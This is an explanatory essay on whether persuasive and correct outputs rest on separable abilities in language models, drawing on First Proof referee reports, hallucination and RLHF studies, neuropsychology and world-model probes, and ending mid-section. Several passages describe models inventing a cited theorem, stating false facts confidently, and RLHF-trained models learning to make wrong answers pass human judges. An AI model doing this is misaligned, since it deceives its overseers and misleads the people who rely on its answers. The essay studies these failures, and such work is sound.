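# Whether convincing and correct outputs draw on separable capabilities in neural networks

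## What it means for convincing and correct to be separable

People now use large language models, which are neural networks that generate text, for answers they could not easily check themselves. An answer that persuades its reader is usually right. But a model can also give a wrong answer that sounds expert, or a right one that persuades nobody, and researchers disagree about why. A network may have a single ability that produces both persuasive and correct answers, so that a model which improves at one will improve at the other. Or it may learn to persuade and to be right separately, so that training can strengthen either ability alone.

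An example of an expert-sounding wrong answer comes from First Proof, a project in which research mathematicians give AI systems problems they have solved but not yet published, and ask experts to referee the proofs. Larry Guth of MIT contributed a problem in metric geometry to the second batch. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was told to prove or carefully cite every intermediate statement, returned a write-up that relied on a "Quoted Theorem". It cited the theorem as Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, and the answer followed immediately from it. The earlier paper exists, but *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains no such statement. The model had invented a theorem that essentially restated the original problem. All three referees caught the error, but a reader who did not know Guth's paper would have found little to object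 to.

Models can also give convincing but wrong answers to simple factual questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a specific title and year, and all three got both wrong. One answer, "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007, looks just like a correct one.

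### Convincing to whom, correct by what standard

An output is *convincing* when a given *judge*, the person or model evaluating it, accepts it as correct with the time and knowledge available to that judge. An output is *correct* when it meets a standard independent of the judge, such as an answer key, a full test suite or a proof checker. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose may have no such standard, in which case the nearest substitute is review by several experts with enough time.

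Whether an output is convincing depends on who is judging it and what they know. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company first believed its proof for problem 2 of the earlier batch was likely correct, then changed its mind about the same proof after reading the organisers' commentary and further analysis from the community. A knowledgeable judge also knows where to look for errors. In *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), Mohammed Abouzaid explains that he was sure two model-written proofs each had a gap before he had found it, because neither discussed whether certain local choices were compatible. In one of them, he located the error only after a careful reading. In the second batch, one wrong proof relied on a property holding everywhere when the literature gives it only *almost* everywhere, an error that Abouzaid and colleagues describe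 as subtle for a non-expert to isolate.

The judge can also be another model, and models tend to grade more leniently than humans. *QEDBench* (2026), a test of AI judges on university-level proofs, found that several judges gave higher scores than human experts did. The inflation reached 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick, which is large given that the experts gave the best model's proofs an average score of 0.91.

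### How models learn, and how researchers look inside them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks one, appends it and repeats. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to raise the probability of whichever token really did come next in a very large body of text. In symbols, it minimises

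−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

with the sum running over all the tokens. A network with this training and no other is a *base model*. Nothing in the formula mentions truth. Truth matters to it only so far as knowing the truth makes the next token easier to predict.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second network (the *reward model*) learns to predict their ratings, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities: whether an output is correct, how a human with limited time rates it, and how the reward model predicts that human would rate it. RLHF optimises the predicted rating,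 so it improves correctness only to the extent that the prediction tracks the human rating and the human rating tracks correctness.

Researchers can record a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts one property from these activations, such as whether a sentence is true. If h is the list of activations, the probe computes w·h + b and predicts that the property is present when the result is positive. Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples, then test the probe on new ones. Accurate predictions show that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations and checking whether the output changes.

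### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. A judge accepts 40 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. After further training, the model answers the same questions again for the same judge.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers the judge accepts | 40 | 42 |
| Right answers the judge rejects | 10 | 8 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 20 | 33 |
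| Wrong answers the judge rejects | 30 | 17 |
| Correctness | 50% | 50% |
| Approval | 60% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 66% |

The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts as right. It rose from 20 out of 50 to 33 out of 50. Overall approval rose by 15 points, while correctness did not change.

It helps to write approval as a sum. If c is the share of answers that are correct, t the share of right answers the judge accepts, and f the false positive rate, then

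approval = c·t + (1 − c)·f.

The approval rate is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60 before training and 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.75 after it. Approval can rise because the model is right more often, because its right answers are easier to recognise, or because its wrong answers are harder to catch. Someone who sees only the approval rate can't tell which of these happened. Here, 13 of the 15 percentage points come from wrong answers being accepted more often. Acceptance also became a worse guide to correctness, since 67% of accepted answers were right before training and 56% were right after it.

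The numbers above are invented, but they resemble real ones. In one of their question-answering experiments, where human judges had three minutes per question, Wen and colleagues found that RLHF raised the judges' false positive rate from 41.0% to 65.1%, while the correctness of the model's answers barely changed. They computed the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise.

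### Four senses of "separable"

The question of whether convincing and correct are separable is really four questions, and people who disagree about it are sometimes answering different ones.

| Separable in | A yes means that | Evidence that would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| behaviour | one quality appears without the other | convincing wrong outputs, or correct unconvincing ones |
| training | one quality can improve without the other | a score that rises while the other stays put, as in the worked example |
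| representation | the network encodes the two differently | probes that read them from different directions in the activations |
| mechanism | different parts of the network compute them | damage to one part that spares the other quality |

A yes in one row does not imply a yes in the next. For example, convincing and correct can be separable in behaviour but not in mechanism. Suppose a single ability drives everything, and an answer needs strength 3 to persuade a certain judge and strength 6 to be right. A model of strength 4 will produce convincing wrong answers without having a second ability. Conversely, a network might have one component for phrasing and another for facts, but if training has always improved them together, its outputs might never show that they are separate.

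The effects of training don't reliably reveal the mechanism either. Training that raises approval but not correctness may have built a separate component for persuasion, but it could just as well have changed which of several available answers the network tends to give. A probe might find separate directions for truth and likely approval even in a model whose outputs are always both true and persuasive, and the same layers might compute both.

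Whether two capabilities are separable also depends on what counts as a part of the network. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found that language models encode grammatical structure and meaning in overlapping sets of neurons but in separate *subspaces*, or groups of directions in the activations. The two are therefore separable if the parts are subspaces, but not if they are individual neurons. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines whether separate mechanisms underlie a related pair of abilities, getting the form of language right and using language to achieve goals in the world.

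### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A wrong answer does not prove that the model was unable to give the right one. *Capability* is what a model is able to do, and *propensity* is what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is successfully showing it; a test score measures performance.

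A model can state a falsehood that it is able to recognise as false. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with at least one false claim. ChatGPT could separately identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 could identify 87%. In this limited sense a model may know the truth and not say it, although both models are now old. Zhang and colleagues propose that a model over-commits to an early error and goes on to justify it.

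Researchers have only recently begun to measure propensities as carefully as capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) offers a formal model of both, with a standard model of capability as a special case. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes how to rate a given tendency in a system from −3 to +3. Scoring rubrics already exist for ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge, which is close to what the invented dissertation titles display.

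The flat 50% in the worked example is therefore ambiguous. The model may have learned nothing new about the questions, or it may have become able to answer more of them while also becoming more inclined to write what the judge likes. To tell which happened, researchers would have to change the prompt, change the incentive or examine the activations.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long faced the same problem with brains. Their standard tool is the *double dissociation*, a pair of findings in which each of two abilities is present while the other is impaired. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* uses the textbook example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

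A double dissociation needs both halves because one half alone could reflect a difference in difficulty. If patients lose ability B and keep ability A, B may be harder, so that any damage would impair it first. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* makes this precise. Suppose two measures A and B both depend on a single source q, and neither falls when q rises. If A is higher in condition 1 than in condition 2, then q must be higher in condition 1, so B cannot be lower there. A single source therefore cannot produce a crossing, with A higher in condition 1 and B higher in condition 2. It can still produce a *simple* dissociation, in which A changes and B does not.

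The worked example is a simple dissociation. A single ability could have produced it by improving enough to make the model's wrong answers more credible but not enough to make any of them correct. Even many convincing wrong answers may show only that convincing a judge is easier than being correct. Ruling out this explanation also requires correct outputs that systematically fail to convince. The ten correct answers that the judge rejected before training aren't enough, since a tired or careless judge would reject a few correct answers from any source.

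Mathematics offers possible examples of correct but unconvincing outputs. Abouzaid and colleagues quote a referee who found one correct proof in First Proof's second batch "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Another correct proof was far too long and used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. For the third batch, in October 2026, First Proof (2026) had referees grade correctness and exposition separately. The top system solved nine of the ten problems, but a third of its responses received negative average scores for exposition, so at least two of its correct proofs must have been badly written. These proofs don't strictly qualify as unconvincing, because the referees accepted them as correct, but a judge with only ten minutes might not have.

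They also point to a weakness in applying the argument to language models. The proof assumes that approval never falls as ability rises. But a more able model may use methods that its judge cannot follow, and lose approval because it has improved. A single ability could then produce the crossing. A convincing double dissociation would have to use judges who can follow the better answers, or show that the rejected answers were no harder to understand than the approved ones.

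Even a sound double dissociation does not establish that two abilities use separate mechanisms. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that the psychologist David Plaut trained in 1995 to get from the spelling of words to their meanings. Damage to one set of connections hurt abstract words more, and damage to another hurt concrete words more, although neither set was a module for either kind of word. Concrete words had more semantic features and so benefited more from one of the routes. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and mechanism, and attributes them to the tails of an ordinary bell curve of performance. This is a good reason to distrust hand-picked examples and ask for averages over many runs. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation is not, in general, a reliable way to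 reveal cognitive structure, and that each case needs to be judged alongside other evidence.

Researchers can choose which parts of an artificial network to damage, which neurologists cannot do with patients. Saha and colleagues took small networks that had learned several cognitive tasks, including responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. In one type of network, removing the neurons that seemed most specialised for each task produced no double dissociation, a score of 0.00 on their index. Removing subspaces produced a score of 0.37 when they allowed only rotations of the activations, and 0.47 when they allowed more general linear maps. A researcher who removed only neurons would therefore have reported that the two tasks were inseparable.

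## The two arguments: one underlying ability, or two

The argument that convincing and correct outputs come from one ability is that expertise gets so hard to fake that a capable enough model will sound convincing because its answers are correct. The argument that they come from two is that a style of writing is much easier to learn than the facts behind it, so a network will learn the style first and can still use it when it doesn't know the facts.

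### The convergence argument

The argument that the two qualities converge goes roughly like this:

1. Facts constrain what experts write. A chemist's account of a reaction depends on what the reaction does.
2. A network can therefore predict expert text well, or answer an expert's questions, only if it tracks those facts.
3. Faking gets harder as the predictions have to be more accurate or the questions become more searching, and eventually it costs more than tracking the facts.
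4. So past some level, the cheapest way to sound right is to be right.

Its best-known defender is Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist. In March 2023 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that next-token prediction might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever answered that a network can predict well only if it grasps "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argued that the statistics of human text have causes, including people's thoughts and feelings, and that a network needs some grasp of those causes to compress the statistics. In the Stanford talk *Inside OpenAI* (Stanford eCorner, 2023), he called accurate prediction the way to "operationalize understanding", or turn a vague notion into something researchers can measure.

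Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, gives sharper examples in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). One is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its prime factors. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but a network reading from left to right sees the product first and would have to factor it to predict the rest, which is much harder. A more ordinary example is the results section of a scientific paper, where the network has to predict experimental results that the scientists only had to record. Predicting a text can therefore take more ability than writing it, and Yudkowsky concludes that training on human text does not limit a network to human-level ability.

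These examples establish an incentive, but not that any network responds to it, and Yudkowsky grants that GPT will not factor large numbers. One commenter on the post objected that its argument concerns the training task, while its title makes a claim about what the trained networks are. Sutskever has become more guarded about how well models generalize, telling Patel in a later interview, in November 2025, that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". If good prediction automatically brought understanding, one would expect models to handle new situations better than they do. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks trained only to predict text come to represent the world it describes.

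The prime number example also shows where the argument stops applying. Yudkowsky contrasts prediction with the training of a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces samples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. To get past the second network, the first can pick two small primes and multiply them. It would need to factor a number only if it had to predict a particular triple. In pretraining, a model must predict the particular next word. A human rater who approves or rejects an answer is more like the second network, because many different answers would satisfy them. The point about prediction therefore supports convergence in base models. For a model trained for approval, the case for convergence depends mostly on the point about expert questioning.

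People make mistakes when they write, so even a base model that predicts their writing well will predict their mistakes. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows someone well enough to play their errors without being prone to them herself. Such a network would track the truth closely and still write falsehoods wherever the likely author would.

### What the judge can catch

A small calculation shows how much rests on the judge. Suppose an answer makes n claims, each of them wrong with probability e, and the judge notices any given error with probability d. A single noticed error is enough for rejection. Each claim then sinks the answer with probability e·d, so the answer passes with probability

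(1 − e·d)ⁿ.

For an answer with 20 claims, this gives:

| Error rate per claim | Answers with no errors | Answers that pass when d = 0.3 | Answers that pass when d = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.08% | 15% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 54% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 82% | 94% | 99.6% |

Accuracy helps a model much more with the more careful judge. Cutting the share of claims it gets wrong from 30% to 1% raises its chance of passing from 15% to 94%. With the less careful judge, the same improvement adds only 11 percentage points, because the model already passes 89% of the time at the higher error rate. Even the more careful judge is far from reliable. At an error rate of 10%, that judge accepts 54% of answers, but only 12% of answers are free of errors, so more than three quarters of the accepted answers contain at least one error.

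Follow-up questions strengthen the case for convergence because they make the model commit to more claims. With 60 claims and a 30% chance of catching each error (d = 0.3), a model with a 10% error rate passes about 16% of the time, compared with about 84% for a model with a 1% error rate.

The formula depends only on the product of e and d. A model with an error rate of 0.3 can raise its chance of passing the careful judge from 15% to 54% either by making a third as many errors or by making the same errors a third as noticeable. The claim that being right is the easiest way to sound right therefore holds when removing errors is easier than hiding them.

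The calculation also assumes that detections are independent, meaning that noticing one error doesn't change the judge's chance of noticing another. This is often untrue of real judges. Suppose three judges in ten know the subject and catch every error, and the other seven catch none. The average detection probability is still 0.3, but an answer with an error rate of 0.3 passes 70% of the time instead of 15%. The invented theorem in First Proof resembles this case, since anyone who knew Guth's earlier paper could reject the whole answer at once.

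Scale alone therefore does not produce convergence. A larger model may well make fewer errors, but a judge's approval rewards this only while the judge can still catch the remaining errors.

### Why style may cost less than facts

The opposing argument is that networks learn style and facts differently. A style is one pattern reused on every topic, so once a network has learned how medical abstracts sound, it can write one about any disease. Learning one fact often reveals little about another, so the network has to learn many facts separately.

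Pretraining can reward a network far more for learning a common stylistic habit than for learning a rare fact. Suppose, for illustration, that a habit appears in a billion training sentences, and knowing it makes each one a tenth of a bit easier to predict. Learning the habit saves 100 million bits. Learning a birthday that the text mentions once saves at most log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. The network will probably learn the habit early and may never learn the birthday.

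Kalai and colleagues use birthdays to make a similar point. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, in the form day-month, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three correctly formatted dates, 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, but all three were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

They also prove a theorem that connects writing to classifying. Any language model can be used to test whether statements are valid, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The model's rate of false output is at least about twice this test's error rate, provided that there are many more wrong answers than right ones and that the model is roughly *calibrated*, which means that its probabilities match how often things turn out true. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that such a test can learn, but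 they are more likely to get birthdays wrong because birthdays follow no pattern.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already derived a lower bound on how often a calibrated base model hallucinates arbitrary facts of this kind. The bound is close to the share of those facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data occur once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if all the training data is true.

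The theorem doesn't force a finished product to present guesses as fact, because a model can say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading discourages this. If a test awards a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing is the better policy, so here again what a model gains from sounding sure depends on the judge.

Studies of models at different stages of training consistently find that models learn form early. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of the model RoBERTa trained on between one million and about 30 billion words. It tested grammar with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one small edit makes a sentence unacceptable; a model passes when it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. After 100 million words, the models were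 within 9 percentage points of humans, and training on about 30 billion words added only 6 points. Scores on a test of common sense, in which a model works out what a pronoun refers to, improved notably only between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

More recent models show a similar order. According to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), OLMo 2 passed 80% on BLiMP within 25 billion training tokens but needed at least 300 billion to score consistently above chance on false-belief tasks, which ask what someone who missed an event would believe. The model in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) began to write well-formed prose between 5 and 13 billion tokens, with no matching jump in its scores on school mathematics, world knowledge or common sense.

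None of this rules out a single ability. As with any simple dissociation, grammar may just need less of it.

### Grammar, register and standing up to questions

These studies also measure less than the ability to convince an expert. Arguments about "sounding right" often treat grammar, expert register and the ability to withstand questions as one thing. Expert register is the vocabulary, layout, citation and hedging that mark a specialist's prose. An argument withstands questions if its claims remain coherent when a specialist asks why they are true or how they apply to a case the text didn't mention. ChatGPT's answer to Guth's problem had the grammar and the register, but it failed as soon as a referee looked up the theorem.

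Some evidence suggests that models can also learn register from little training data. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned base models on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, written in a set format of sub-questions and answers. About 100 examples were enough to remove most of the formatting errors, while reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples rose into the thousands.

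They then trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on 1,000 mathematics examples and another on LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen chatbot-style answers. The mathematics copy solved 46.5% of the test problems and the LIMA copy 14.7%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time. These comparisons measure GPT-4o's preference, not whether the answers were correct. The pattern did not hold on questions that require combining several facts, where GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model by 57% to 20%.

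Fine-tuning on a hundred examples may have brought out a style that the models had already learned from an enormous amount of text, so the small number of examples does not prove that style is shallow. Fine-tuning can bring out other abilities just as easily. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measure how hard it is to adapt a model by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. That length cannot be computed exactly, so they search for short programs and treat the shortest they find as an upper limit. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes, about the size of one image, adapted models to perform strongly on some of the tasks tested, which were mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions. If a small program can bring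 out mathematical ability, then the ease of bringing out a style does not show that style is a lesser or separate ability.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) restores some support for the argument that convincing outputs are easier to achieve than correct ones. It isolates the part of fine-tuning that only restyles a base model's words. Restyling accounted for most of the gain in safety and in avoiding toxic language, but it left a gap on mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Register is therefore easy to bring out of a base model, while correctness is harder to bring out on some tasks. These results don't settle which of the two is easier to learn initially. Experiments that train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's answers test this more directly.

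### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) offers the best-developed theory of two abilities. *Formal linguistic competence* is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, including which words exist, what they mean and how they combine. *Functional linguistic competence* is the use of language to do things in the world, which draws on reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. The paper warns against two fallacies, that whatever is good at language must be good at thought, and that whatever is bad at thought must be a bad model of language.

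The argument for two abilities is based on evidence from the human brain. Brain scans show that a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, the *language network*, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all their language, usually after a stroke, yet some can still play chess, do sums and reason about causes. People with semantic dementia, by contrast, continue to speak but lose knowledge such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, and they fail even when the test uses pictures. Together the two conditions form a double dissociation, and semantic dementia is perhaps the closest human parallel to a fluent model that gets its facts wrong.

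Other researchers dispute this reading. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* cites Murphy and Woolnough, who think the work relies too heavily on brain scans, and Forkel and Hagoort, who question whether formal and functional language use can be separated at all. *The curious case of the Cat Rescue* points out that people with aphasia often also have trouble with memory, attention or spatial tasks. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, an imaging study of native signers, argues that "non-verbal" tests may involve language. Someone arranging pictures into a story, for instance, has to understand and construct the story.

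Defenders reply that damage from a stroke can cross the boundaries between functional areas, so abilities that rely on neighbouring areas will often fail together even if they are separate. *The language network is not engaged in object categorization* reports that participants with aphasia did worse as a group at one kind of sorting task, but two of them, who could name fewer than 5 of 60 pictured objects, sorted as well as healthy people did. Much of the argument rests on individual cases like these, which critics of double dissociation trust least. The scanning results seem stronger. In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, language areas responded more to sentences than to nonwords in all six versions of a reading task, while activity in a different network varied with the task.

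*Large Language Models* (2023) argues that the distinction can be useful without the neuroscience. Even a settled account of the brain would not establish whether the two abilities are separate in artificial networks. Mahowald and colleagues suspect that a model that uses language as people do would need or benefit from separate mechanisms, whether engineers build them in or they emerge in training. They grant that a system without such divisions could in principle behave the same way, and that a model could acquire much functional competence from text alone. Researchers have since looked for the division in the circuits of language models.

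The failures that Mahowald and colleagues cite, such as GPT-4's trouble multiplying large numbers, are a poor guide to current systems, the best of which can now solve most of First Proof's research problems. A deeper problem is that their distinction between formal and functional competence doesn't separate convincing output from correct output. Their examples of functional competence include the ability "to cajole, prevaricate, and flatter". Persuading someone requires knowing what they believe and what they will check, so it is a functional ability, like reasoning and factual knowledge. If formal and functional competence were cleanly separate, that would explain how a model can write fluent nonsense, but it wouldn't show whether winning over an expert and being right depend on the same ability.

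### A sociologist among physicists

The sociologist Harry Collins, who has studied the scientists who search for gravitational waves since the 1970s, tested something close to this question on himself in 2006. He uses the term *interactional expertise* for the ability to talk like a specialist without being able to do the specialist's work. He and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered the same questions about the field, and nine researchers compared the answers without knowing who had written which. Seven could not tell which answers were the physicist's, and the other two thought Collins's were.

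One of the questions described an imaginary wave that makes a ring of particles grow and shrink while it stays circular, and asked whether a laser interferometer could detect it. An interferometer compares the lengths of two arms set at right angles. A wave from directly overhead would change both lengths equally and go undetected, but a wave travelling along one arm would change only the other arm's length, which the interferometer could detect. It's hard to see how anyone could get this right from a feel for how physicists talk, without picturing the instrument and working out what the wave does to it.

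On balance the result helps the convergence side, because it is what one would expect if surviving an expert's questions requires tracking the facts. Collins could pass as a physicist without being able to do a physicist's job, which seems to favour two abilities. But he had learned a great deal of physics over three decades of conversation with physicists, and his answers passed because they were good. The test therefore separated talking about physics from doing it, but did not separate convincing answers from correct ones.

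Collins and his colleagues similarly found that colour-blind people, who grow up surrounded by talk about colours, could pass in conversation as people with normal colour vision. People without perfect pitch, who rarely spend much time with those who have it, could not pass as having it. Immersion in the talk made the difference, and a language model is exposed to more talk than any sociologist.

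This is limited evidence, because the physicists judged only a few written answers, and a request for a long calculation might have exposed Collins quickly. An impostor needs to know only the facts that the questions test, and weaker judges test fewer of them. For example, in 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published deliberate nonsense about quantum gravity in the cultural studies journal *Social Text*, whose editors had not asked a physicist to review it.

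### Replies on both sides

Defenders of convergence can answer the argument that correct answers are harder to learn than convincing ones by pointing out that birthdays are an unusual kind of fact. Nothing about a person predicts the date. Much of what experts know follows from general principles, as the interferometer's response follows from its geometry, and a network that learns the principle gets many facts from it. Questioning also makes invention harder. True claims never contradict one another, but a bluffer who makes twenty claims has to keep all 190 pairs consistent and avoid contradicting what the questioner already knows.

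The other side's best reply is that a model can learn about its judge as well as about the world. It can exploit the same oversight by a rater on every topic. If people seldom check citations, inventing plausible ones will raise a model's ratings in medicine, law and history alike. It may then be easier for a more capable model to lower d than e.

A version of this reply appears in the discussion under Buck Shlegeris's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022). The commenter davidad observes that people approve of impressive-looking confabulations far more than of "I don't know". Ordinary text that looks well reasoned also tends to be coherent and consistent with other information, and a network trained to predict that text preserves some of this correlation. He argues that reinforcement learning then rewards the look of good reasoning until the correlation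 breaks down. If he is right, we would expect the rise in false positive rates that Wen and colleagues measured two years later.

Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, gave the idea a mathematical form in the same discussion. Their imaginary model has three latent abilities. A produces text that is both true and persuasive, B produces text that is true with no effect on persuasiveness, and C produces text that is persuasive with no effect on truth. The abilities contribute random amounts a, b and c, and the model's policy is a set of weights α, β and γ that add up to 1:

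truth = αa + βb

persuasiveness = αa + γc.

Suppose the weights start at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the averages of a, b and c are 6, 6 and 8. The model's output then averages 4.2 for truth and 5.4 for persuasiveness. Training that rewards only persuasiveness shifts all the weight to C, because c's average is higher than a's. Persuasiveness rises to 8 and truth drops to 0. But if c averaged 4, the same training would shift all the weight to A, and truth and persuasiveness would both rise to 6. Whether the training raises or lowers truth therefore depends on whether this judge finds honest persuasion more or less persuasive than the other kind.

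Selecting the most persuasive outputs has a milder effect than training. If a and c vary by the same amount, each extra point of persuasiveness under the starting weights comes with about 0.74 more points of truth on average. Selection benefits from this correlation, which training can destroy by changing the weights.

Marks has little confidence in the example, and Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, explains much of the problem. The example builds in a trade-off because the weights must add up to 1, so the model can rely more on one ability only by relying less on another. It also keeps the abilities fixed, whereas real training might improve A. The example works out what would follow if truth and persuasion had separate abilities, but because it assumes those abilities exist, it provides no evidence that they do.

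The two arguments are also compatible in one respect. A model that has to deceive a good judge needs to know the truth, if only to avoid falsehoods the judge would catch. Pressure from expert judges could therefore give a network excellent knowledge, so that the abilities to be convincing and to be correct converge. The network still might not tend to give true answers.

### What each argument predicts

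The arguments lead to different expectations about experiments, though less often than the heat of the debate would suggest.

| Experiment | If sounding right comes to require being right | If a network learns style and facts separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train a network to predict records of a small closed world | It tracks the state of that world, even in unusual positions | It learns shortcuts that fail in unusual positions |
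| Fine-tune a model on an expert's style | Any gain in approval disappears when judges can question and check | Approval rises after a few examples on many topics, while correctness barely moves |
| Reward a model for approval | The false positive rate rises with weak judges but not with strong ones | It rises with strong judges too, as the model learns what they miss |
| Give successive models the same judges | A growing share of the accepted answers is right | Errors persist among accepted answers and become harder to find |
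| Damage parts of the network | A loss of factual knowledge also makes answers less convincing to experts | Either quality can survive the loss of the other |

Both arguments predict that models will give wrong answers that convince hurried or ignorant judges, so such answers do little to decide between them. Experiments that vary only the judge or only the model are more informative. The results are hardest to interpret when a much stronger model is paired with the same weak judge. The model may make fewer errors, or errors that are harder to see. In both cases the judge catches fewer errors and approves more answers, so the experimenter also needs a measure of correctness that does not depend on the judge.

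## Whether learning to predict builds a model of the world

The argument that convincing and correct outputs converge assumes that a network must track the facts to predict well. This is hard to test on ordinary text because nobody has a complete record of the facts behind it. Researchers therefore train small networks on closed worlds, such as a board game or a street map, whose exact state they can compute at every step. They can then check whether the network has a *world model*, an internal representation of the world's state and behavior that it uses to produce its output.

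### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment uses Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of random legal moves, each given as a list of the squares played. They never showed the network a board or the rules, or told it which squares were neighbours. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorised games can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any game that opened on one particular square, which removed a quarter of the game tree, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on games it had not seen.

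To test whether the network represented the board, the researchers trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. A more flexible probe, a small two-layer network, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

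They then tested whether the network used this information. They adjusted the activations until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the edit had changed nothing. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, so the edits can't simply have triggered a memorised continuation.

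The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, found that the network encodes the board linearly, but by whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Those roles swap every turn, so no single direction in the activations represents "black".

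A network could compute an accurate board without using anything like the rules of Othello. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis that found Othello-GPT's world model to be fragmented. The analysis's title describes what the network learned as "a bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules that together usually give the right board.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

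Othello-GPT passed a demanding test when its moves followed the edited board, but predicting legal moves can be a much easier test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

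Vafa and colleagues' main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, one per intersection. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some networks learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. Nearly 100% of the next directions the networks predicted were legal. When the researchers asked for complete routes between new pairs of places, 96% to 99% were valid, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

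They then tested whether the networks treated places consistently over longer stretches, using two measures:

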